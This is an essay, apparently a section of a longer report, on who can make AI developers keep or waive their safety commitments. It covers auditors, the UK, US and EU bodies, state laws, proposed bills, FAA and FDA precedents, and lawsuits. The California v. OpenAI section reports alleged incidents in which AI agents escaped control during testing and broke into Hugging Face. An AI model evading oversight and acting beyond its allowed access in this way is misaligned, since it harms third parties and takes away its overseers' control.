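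Auditors are slower than boards. METR's study of research acceleration took eleven weeks, though it was a broad investigation of a hard question. Embedded evaluators could judge a narrower request, such as replacing one safeguard with another, much faster. Anthropic's 30-day period for comments on a full Risk Report is a reasonable upper limit for most waivers, provided the developer keeps its promise in the meantime.

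Auditors' resistance to capture depends almost entirely on how their job is set up. In Gujarat, the same firms that lied under one set of rules mostly told the truth under another. AI auditors now work under rules closer to the first set, since the developer invites them, decides what they may publish and can decline to invite them back. METR has been willing to embarrass its hosts anyway, to its staff's credit, but later auditors might be less brave. The cheapest protection would be back-checks for AI audits, in which a second team with the same confidential access re-examines a random sample of the first team's reviews.

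## Government safety institutes and regulators

Private evaluators such as METR see only what a developer agrees to show them, and they can do no more than publish what they find. A legislature could give officials a right to the evidence and the power to refuse a waiver. The European Union has come closest to doing this. In Britain and the United States, the institutes that know most about dangerous models can't give orders. Some state officials can punish a developer, but they mostly enforce rules that the developer wrote and can change.

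### Bodies that test and bodies that can punish

The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but they need the developer's permission. The institute has no regulatory powers, and in 2024 it said that it would not certify any system as safe and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything like testing before release, although several had agreed to it at the Bletchley Park summit almost six months earlier. Testing has since become routine at some companies, but any company could still refuse a test it expected to go badly.

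The American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also relies on developers' consent. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

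CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models, is poorly equipped to judge difficult cases. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its findings on the models it tests, and its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account, in which three senior officials would answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and attention. Others fear that political staff will alter or suppress its findings, which outsiders can't check for while the centre doesn't publish them.

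Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models without the developer's consent. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary through its source code. It can also order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

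| Body | What it can see | Whose consent it needs | Can it refuse a waiver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, often before release | The developer's | No |
| CAISSI (US) | Models, sometimes before release | The developer's | No |
| EU AI Office | Documents, unredacted frameworks, and models on the EU market | Nobody's | Not directly, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
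| California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Nobody's, but the developer writes them | No, though the attorney general can sue for a fine if the developer breaks its framework |
| New York's attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Similar disclosures, from January 2027 | Nobody's, but the developer writes them | No, though the attorney general can sue for a fine over missing or false reports |

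### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 applies in full to developers that train the largest models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for any of them.

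A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law doesn't define the term, so the developer makes the first judgement about which changes count.

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until outside experts have tested its safeguards. Its executives delete the promise on 1 March and release the model on 2 March. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment with the release, including how far outsiders took part. But it has until 31 March to publish the new framework and explain the change, four weeks after people started using the model. The state could argue that a developer may not rely on a framework it has yet to publish. If the state won, the fine would be at most $1 million per violation, compared with the roughly $81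 billion Anthropic raised in its public offering.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance, so the justification has to be honest, though it doesn't have to be good. This gives the state some power to police claims that circumstances have changed. A developer that falsely claimed a rival had released an unprotected model could be liable, while one that gave a truthful but foolish reason would not be.

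New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard developers could not have amended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar prohibition. New York's final version takes effect in January 2027, creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

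The EU relies on a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. A signatory must send the AI Office its unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming each. An update must include a record of what changed and why. The signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, by criteria it chooses and must justify.

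The developer therefore decides first in Europe too, but there a regulator can overrule it. The AI Act also has a procedure that suits waivers unusually well. When the Commission is considering action over a systemic risk, the company can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding. The company could then no longer escape these commitments by editing its own document. But the act covers models that companies put on the EU market. It gives regulators much less power over models that a developer uses only for its own research, and some of the most important commitments concern such models.

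### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was the first public test of SB 53. OpenAI argued that its framework required the disputed misalignment safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. According to Nolan, Midas replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. Midas also said that a company should clarify an unclear rule before the release. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A developer can adopt any plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

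SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so OpenAI might not have violated it by saying that it complied. The duty to follow the framework has no such exemption. If a court read the framework as Midas does, OpenAI would have broken the law even if it had sincerely misunderstood its own document.

No court had the chance to decide. Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions, so Midas could not. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over the break-in at Hugging Face. If the office privately rejected the complaint, other developers and the public would not learn which reading of the framework it accepted, and the next company with an ambiguous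 safeguard would have no ruling to follow.

### Blocking models without a licensing law

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a release within days without a new statute. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to share their most capable models before launch. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the review was voluntary and gave the government no authority to block a launch. The order itself disclaimed any licensing requirement.

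Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the general public lost access as well. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch twelve days later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes these events and concludes that the programme is voluntary "in name only". The Center is a think tank that usually opposes the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation on the other side of US politics, had reached the same conclusion in June.

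This was faster than most auditors could have managed. But the officials were judging a release, and nobody has shown that they considered whether Anthropic or OpenAI had kept its promises. The standard they used is secret. The administration finished a testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the process "almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. A developer seeking permission to drop a safeguard would not know what evidence to bring, and a rival could suspect that the decision had depended more on friendship with the president than on evidence.

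The legal basis is also weak. The legal journal Just Security argued that the administration could not create mandatory licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly frustrate an attempt. Export controls already exist, so they partly avoid this objection. But they were designed to keep technology from foreigners, and they are poorly suited to deciding whether a developer may abandon a safety commitment. They can block access to a model but can't make a developer keep its testing promises.

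The administration has meanwhile handed the routine checking to the companies. Six developers signed its voluntary accord in September. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

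### Who could say no under the bills before Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, but none was close to becoming law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. In October, Politico had published a fourth proposal, a confidential draft that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and The Next Web described its main terms. The proposals differ most in who has to prove what before a model goes ahead.

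| Proposal | Who may say no | On what showing | When a no takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, using private evaluators | That the model is dangerous, with no binding federal standard to measure it against | When the regulator acts |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, using private evaluators | The developer must obtain approval | Before release |
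| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary, using government evaluators inside the companies | That the model fails federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency halts almost at once, most other measures 18 months after enactment |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, if the government asks | That a catastrophic risk is imminent | When the court agrees |

The MONITOR Act requires a developer to wait if it gets no response, whereas Anthropic's draft lets it proceed unless the government persuades a judge that a catastrophe is imminent. That is hard to prove for the risks that waivers usually involve, because dropping a safeguard might make a disaster only slightly more likely. Even that increase could be far too large, but few judges would call the disaster imminent. Safety advocates criticised the draft as weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The draft would also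 have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later, in a November essay, Amodei supported letting governments block internal training as well as releases, which goes well beyond the draft.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bill by two Republican congressmen, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described that version as uniform national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision adds the power to block a model and leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not signed on to it. Because the revision sets no binding safety standard, its regulator would probably judge each developer by the developer's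 own framework. It would then matter more who may change the framework.

The SAFE AI Act reaches furthest into a company's internal work. According to Hashim and colleagues, federal evaluators would test models before a developer used them internally, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow. The government could then enforce promises to pause development. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait for evaluators the act's biggest problem. A developer could finish rewriting its commitments long before then.

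All of these bills address whether a model is dangerous, but as reported, none addresses whether a developer may abandon a safety commitment. A regulator could fill that gap by making a developer's commitments conditions of approval, so that the developer would need permission to change them.

The Constitution may limit how strict a US licensing law can be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor had to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban and carry the burden of proof. US courts have not settled whether an AI model's output counts as protected speech. If they decide that it does, the MONITOR Act could work more like Anthropic's draft than the Act's sponsors intend.

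### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

Even a regulator with strong legal powers can let the company it regulates do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of airliner, but it delegates much of the work. Employees paid by Boeing reviewed the company's designs and approved documents on the FAA's behalf.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Late in development, Boeing made the software much more powerful. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers did not know about this change. The software contributed to two crashes, which later led shareholders to sue Boeing's directors.

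In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". It cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA perceived undue pressure. It also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Under Carpenter and Moss's strict test, these reversals are better evidence of capture than the 737 MAX crashes, because they show officials moving towards the company's position at its request.

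The FAA was also slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX despite evidence of serious risk. In December 2018, after the first crash, its staff estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the fault wasn't corrected. The agency had warned pilots, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Once the FAA changed its mind, it grounded the fleet within hours, so legal procedure had not caused the delay.

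Another official inquiry, however, supported delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and worth keeping, partly because the FAA could not hire enough engineers to do all the work itself. AI regulators have even more trouble hiring enough engineers. The FAA wrote the standards that Boeing's employees applied, but under SB 53 the developer both writes and applies the standard, and under the White House accord it hires the auditor.

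### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

A regulator with fewer resources did much better in 1960, when the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. The case went to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law then allowed a company to start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. Kelsey judged the safety evidence incomplete and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the clock each time. The company contacted her or her superiors about 50 times to press for approval.

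In November 1961 doctors in Germany connected thalidomide with severe birth defects, and in March 1962 Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 known cases occurred in the United States. Most of those cases involved samples from the company, which had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors and described this as investigation. A developer could similarly weaken a regulator's refusal by giving a model to thousands of "trusted partners".

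Kelsey could object to thalidomide before she knew it caused birth defects, because she needed only to find that the company had not shown it was safe. Under Anthropic's draft, a regulator could not do this, because officials would have to prove the danger themselves. Whoever judges waiver requests should be able to refuse one because the evidence is inadequate, as METR nearly did with Anthropic's first Risk Report.

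Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 1962. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the reform had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. Deadlines can reduce this kind of caution, but they may also cause errors. In a 2008 study, Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, a regulator that runs out of time to decide on a waiver should have to refuse it for the time being, so that the deadline doesn't push it towards approval.

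### When the government wants the promise broken

These cases depend on the government wanting developers to keep their promises, but in early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop two of its promises.

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department under a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million, but did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the evening of 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel it, or label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary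 might use for sabotage.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. The department formally applied it in early March. Within about a day of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI reached an agreement to serve the department's classified systems.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial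 losses. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration was still fighting for the designation in court in August.

The department denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic feared. It also had a serious argument that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Most people would not want weapons makers to choose which wars to support. Anthropic replied that its models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do with data the government can legally buy. The department could have settled the disagreement by buying from someone else. The supply-chain label went much further, because it threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

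Even if a government can release a developer from a promise on the public's behalf, Hegseth's demand is a poor example, because his department was the customer that would gain from the waiver. The promise about surveillance also protected Americans from their own government, so letting the government cancel it would defeat its purpose. A commitment that limits what the state may do needs an arbiter outside the executive branch, such as a legislature or a court.

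The episode also counts in favour of letting developers judge themselves. In the week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it kept these two limits at considerable risk to its business, and was stricter than the government. SB 53 would offer little help to a company in this position, because the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A federal contract that required a developer to remove a safeguard could therefore override its duty under California law to keep it.

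Governments also have reason to side with developers when they want their technology and investment. In 2025 the UK signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services and to encourage investment. The department that signed them also runs the AI Security Institute. The institute's testers may be honest, but their minister would have mixed feelings about a finding that embarrassed a partner.

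### Democratic authority and the four tests

No developer can fire a regulator or cut its pay, so governments have basic independence from the company. They are less independent of the outcome, because a government may want a model for its armed forces, a successful national industry or revenge on a critic. The US government's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 make it hard to tell whether its decisions were motivated by safety or a grudge. The Center for American Progress accepted that the June export controls might have been legitimate. But they affected a company that the administration was already fighting in court, and because the process was secret, nobody outside could rule out a connection.

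Government bodies vary widely in expertise. The UK institute can test a frontier model competently, while a state attorney general would have to hire someone who could. But governments have intelligence that no other arbiter has, and their agencies may know whether a foreign state can steal a model's weights or how close a Chinese rival is to a given capability. Several escape clauses depend on such facts, and a developer that invokes one may be guessing at them.

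Governments can refuse quickly when officials already have the power and the will, as the US administration did in June 2026. Getting that power takes much longer. Congress has not yet passed any of its bills, and the strongest would need another year and a half to take full effect.

Regulators face pressure from the industry they oversee, as the FAA did, and from the politicians above them. Separate funding and limits on taking jobs in the industry help protect them from companies, while fixed terms and published reasons help protect them from a president. CAISI is vulnerable to both kinds of pressure because it has a small budget, no permanent director and no recent publications.

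Defenders of government control can accept most of these criticisms and still reply that only a government has democratic authority. Anthropic's trustees and METR's staff don't answer to the people who would bear the risk of a waiver, whereas voters can at least remove a government that is reckless with their safety. This is the best argument for a public arbiter, and it doesn't require officials to be cleverer than engineers, because how much danger to accept is a political choice.

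The argument is strong when a legislature has set a public standard and officials give reasons for applying it, but weak when officials use a secret framework, because voters can't object to a standard they have never seen. Even an ideal law would have authority over only part of the problem, since a US regulator could approve a waiver that would also endanger people in Lagos or Osaka, who had no vote.

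## Courts

Judges have made companies, and sometimes governments, keep their word, and neither side in a lawsuit can dismiss the judge. But judges can't start cases themselves. Someone with a right to sue has to show that the developer broke a law, and no US law specifically forbids abandoning a voluntary safety commitment. Anyone who sues over an abandoned commitment therefore has to allege some other wrong, such as breach of contract or investor fraud.

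### Who may sue

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered, or soon face, a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court order can remedy. This rule, called standing, keeps most people from suing over a dropped safety commitment. If a waiver raised the chance of a catastrophe next year from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, everyone would be slightly worse off, but nobody could point to an injury that the rest of the country didn't share. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", though it has sometimes accepted a substantial risk. In 2021 it ruled against 6,332 people whom the credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists. TransUnion had never sent their reports to any business, and the Court held that they could not claim damages for the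 risk that it might.

State courts can be more generous about who may sue, but legislation often limits them too. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike in California over its public statements about its suppliers' factories, although he had lost nothing himself. The state's highest court let the case proceed, and Nike settled. In 2004 California's voters changed the law, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property.

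People already hurt by a product have standing to sue. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a Californian who blames OpenAI for nearly causing his death seeks damages and a court order requiring safeguards for other users. For catastrophic risks, though, there is no such plaintiff until the catastrophe has happened. State attorneys general don't need an injury of their own, so they are the most likely to challenge a dropped commitment in court. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

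### Contracts and reliance

A contract requires an offer definite enough to enforce, an acceptance, and something given in exchange. An announcement to the whole world can be an offer. In 1892 an English court enforced an advertisement that promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using a "smoke ball" as directed. The seller had said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious.

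A safety framework is harder to enforce because the developer asks the public for nothing and promises no payment. American courts often treat such documents as mere statements of policy. Northwest Airlines gave passengers' records to NASA despite a privacy policy on its website. A federal court in Minnesota ruled in 2004 that the policy was not a contract, partly because the passengers didn't claim to have read it.

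Promissory estoppel can make a promise binding even if the promisor received nothing in return. The promisor must have had reason to expect that someone would rely on the promise, that person must have relied on it, and leaving the promise unenforced must be unjust. In 1982 two Minnesota newspapers promised a political consultant, Dan Cohen, that they would not name him as a source. They named him, he lost his job, and the courts eventually let him keep an award of $200,000.

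An AI researcher might have a similar claim if she turned down a better-paid job because Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready. But Anthropic would reply that nobody could reasonably rely on a policy it had reserved the right to revise. Even if she won, a court would probably award her the lost wages and leave the waiver in place.

Customers could avoid most of these problems. A bank buying access to a model could insist on a contract that forbids the developer to drop certain tests without the bank's consent. The bank would then have standing to sue, and the judge would have specific wording to apply. But the bank could also waive that term in return for a discount, and the public would have no say.

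### Misleading consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The main obstacle is that a developer may have misled nobody if it made a promise sincerely and then dropped it openly. The FTC has a much better case against a developer that continues to advertise a safeguard after abandoning it.

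The FTC has occasionally objected to a company changing its promises. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, an education company that had promised not to rent out customers' data. Gateway then published a looser policy and applied it to data it already held. The FTC called this unfair, and the company settled. An AI developer might similarly have to keep its old commitments for customers who signed up under them. However, those customers can cancel their subscriptions, whereas Gateway's customers could not take back their data.

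An FTC order may be more useful than the accusation that leads to it, because it turns a commitment the developer could change alone into a duty it can change only with the government's agreement. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and the company said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The FTC may still close the inquiry without accusing anyone.

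### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls over the attack on Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public. He alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests, but broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

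Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that he also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on how the judge counts violations. Each defendant would owe $250,000 if the judge counted a hundred misleading statements, or $2.5 billion if the judge counted a million misled users instead.

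In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. This may persuade a judge that OpenAI is no worse than its rivals, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI's public statements were true.

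The case concerns an alleged breach that OpenAI never announced, so an arbiter who waits for waiver requests would miss it. The case also shows why a court's power to compel evidence matters. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. Bonta complains that OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A judge can order the company to hand over more and penalise it for refusing.

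Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. The University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) reports that the state's complaint opens with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", followed by "Not so". According to Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well*, Florida also alleges that OpenAI gave safety 1–2% of its computing power instead of the promised 20%. If that allegation goes to trial, a court may have to decide how to count the 20%, which OpenAI's staff reportedly never learned.

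### Fraud on investors

Anthropic became open to a new kind of lawsuit when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). To win a typical securities fraud case, investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, that they relied on what it said, and that they lost money as a result. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over errors in the prospectus without proving that Anthropic knew of them.

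Regulators have applied these laws to safety claims. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after the crashes. Anthropic has more protection because it warned investors at length. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counted more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. But a federal appeals court held in 2023, in a case against Facebook, that warnings don't protect a company that describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. A developer that has already dropped a safeguard therefore takes a risk by telling investors that it "may" do so.

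Relying on investors is a problem because their interests can be opposed to the public's. If a commitment costs $1 billion a year, dropping it may raise the share price, and shareholders who gained have nothing to sue over. They lose money only if a disaster or scandal follows. Securities law is therefore better at punishing a lie about a waiver than at preventing a bad waiver. It may still make more information public. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Anthropic would face many more questions as a public company, and would answer them partly to win investors' trust.

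### Charity law and Musk v. OpenAI

Charity law protects assets given for a public purpose. A plaintiff has to show what the purpose was and that those in charge departed from it. The main obstacle is again standing, because the attorney general usually enforces these duties and an ordinary donor often can't.

Elon Musk got further in court than most donors do. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later accused its leaders of betraying its charitable mission for profit. He first sued at the end of February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court that August. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put his claim at $150 billion.

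Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial in late April 2026. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury heard three weeks of testimony, deliberated for two hours on 18 May and found that Musk had missed a three-year time limit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it that day and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that it did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that Musk called the result a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal.

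Developers often abandon safety commitments gradually, which makes time limits on lawsuits hard to apply. An early suit may fail because nothing has gone wrong yet, but waiting may let the limit expire if a court counts from the first warning signs. OpenAI's promise of computing power, for example, runs until July 2027, but reports that the company was not keeping it appeared in May 2024. If the three-year limit applied and a court counted from those reports, the right to sue would expire two months before the promise did.

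### Suing over a public benefit

Anthropic's shareholders can also sue directors who fail to balance profit against the company's public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

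Listing therefore made Anthropic far easier to sue. Challengers previously needed 2% of the company, worth $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and only the founders, a few large investors and business partners could reach that. They now need only $2 million of shares, so at the offer price of $83, 241 people with 100 shares each could bring a case together. OpenAI is still unlisted, so its challengers need 2%, or roughly $15 billion of shares at the value Not For Private Gain puts on the foundation's stake.

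Plaintiffs below the threshold can't avoid it by filing a different kind of lawsuit. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, but the current text also covers "any other type of action". In a derivative suit, shareholders must also have owned shares at the time of the decision they are challenging. An advocacy group that wants to challenge a waiver this way would therefore have to buy shares before the waiver.

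Winning is much harder than getting into court, because judges defer to directors who have studied the evidence. The experts Ortutay interviewed also thought Anthropic had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

### "Our rivals did not stop"

Suppose a developer made a binding promise to pause and then kept going because its rivals had not paused. Courts have long heard promisors argue that circumstances have changed, and they apply three main doctrines to such arguments.

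A promisor can plead impracticability if an event makes performance extremely difficult or costly. Both sides must have assumed the event would not happen, and the promisor must not have caused it or accepted the risk of it. Frustration of purpose applies when performance is still possible but has become pointless. In *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a man who had hired rooms in London to watch Edward VII's coronation procession did not have to pay the balance after the king fell ill and the procession did not take place.

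The third doctrine, hardship, is more common in continental Europe. Under the model rules of Unidroit, an intergovernmental body that works on commercial law, a party can ask to renegotiate if unforeseeable events beyond its control have fundamentally upset the balance of the contract. If the talks fail, a court can adapt the contract or end it. The request doesn't entitle the party to stop performing in the meantime. That would be a good rule for waivers too.

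A foreseeable risk usually doesn't excuse breaking a promise, because a promisor who foresaw it could have made an exception for it. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a Californian leased premises in 1941 to sell new cars. A few months later the government restricted car sales because of the war, and he stopped paying rent. The state's highest court held him to the lease. Car dealers had known that war might disrupt their trade, and since he had not provided for this in the lease, the court inferred that he had accepted the risk.

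AI developers have known about their competitors from the start. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, contained an exception for a reckless rival, so the company foresaw the problem and decided when it would excuse a breach. A court would be reluctant to add a wider exception afterwards. There is even stronger evidence that developers knew about competitive pressure when they made later promises. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it used AI to build better AI.

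In *Transatlantic Financing v. United States* (1966), a federal appeals court said that foreseeability isn't conclusive, because nobody can write a clause for everything they might foresee. A developer could say that it expected competition but not such fast competition. It would still have to show that pausing had become impracticable. In the 1966 case, the closure of the Suez Canal forced a ship to take a longer route, which added about $44,000 to the cost of a contract worth about $306,000. The court refused to make the customer pay the difference. A pause can cost billions, but Anthropic could afford one after its public offering. A developer can always keep a promise not to train a model without a particular safeguard, even if nobody knows how to build that safeguard. The developer also helped to create the race it complains of, since its own releases put pressure on its rivals.

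The doctrine of frustration of purpose gives the developer a better argument, at least for dangers such as terrorism, because a safeguard on one model can achieve little if terrorists can use a rival's unprotected model instead. But the safeguard exists to protect the public, so the public should decide whether it still does.

In negligence cases, courts have also rejected the excuse that the defendant followed common industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tugs had radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

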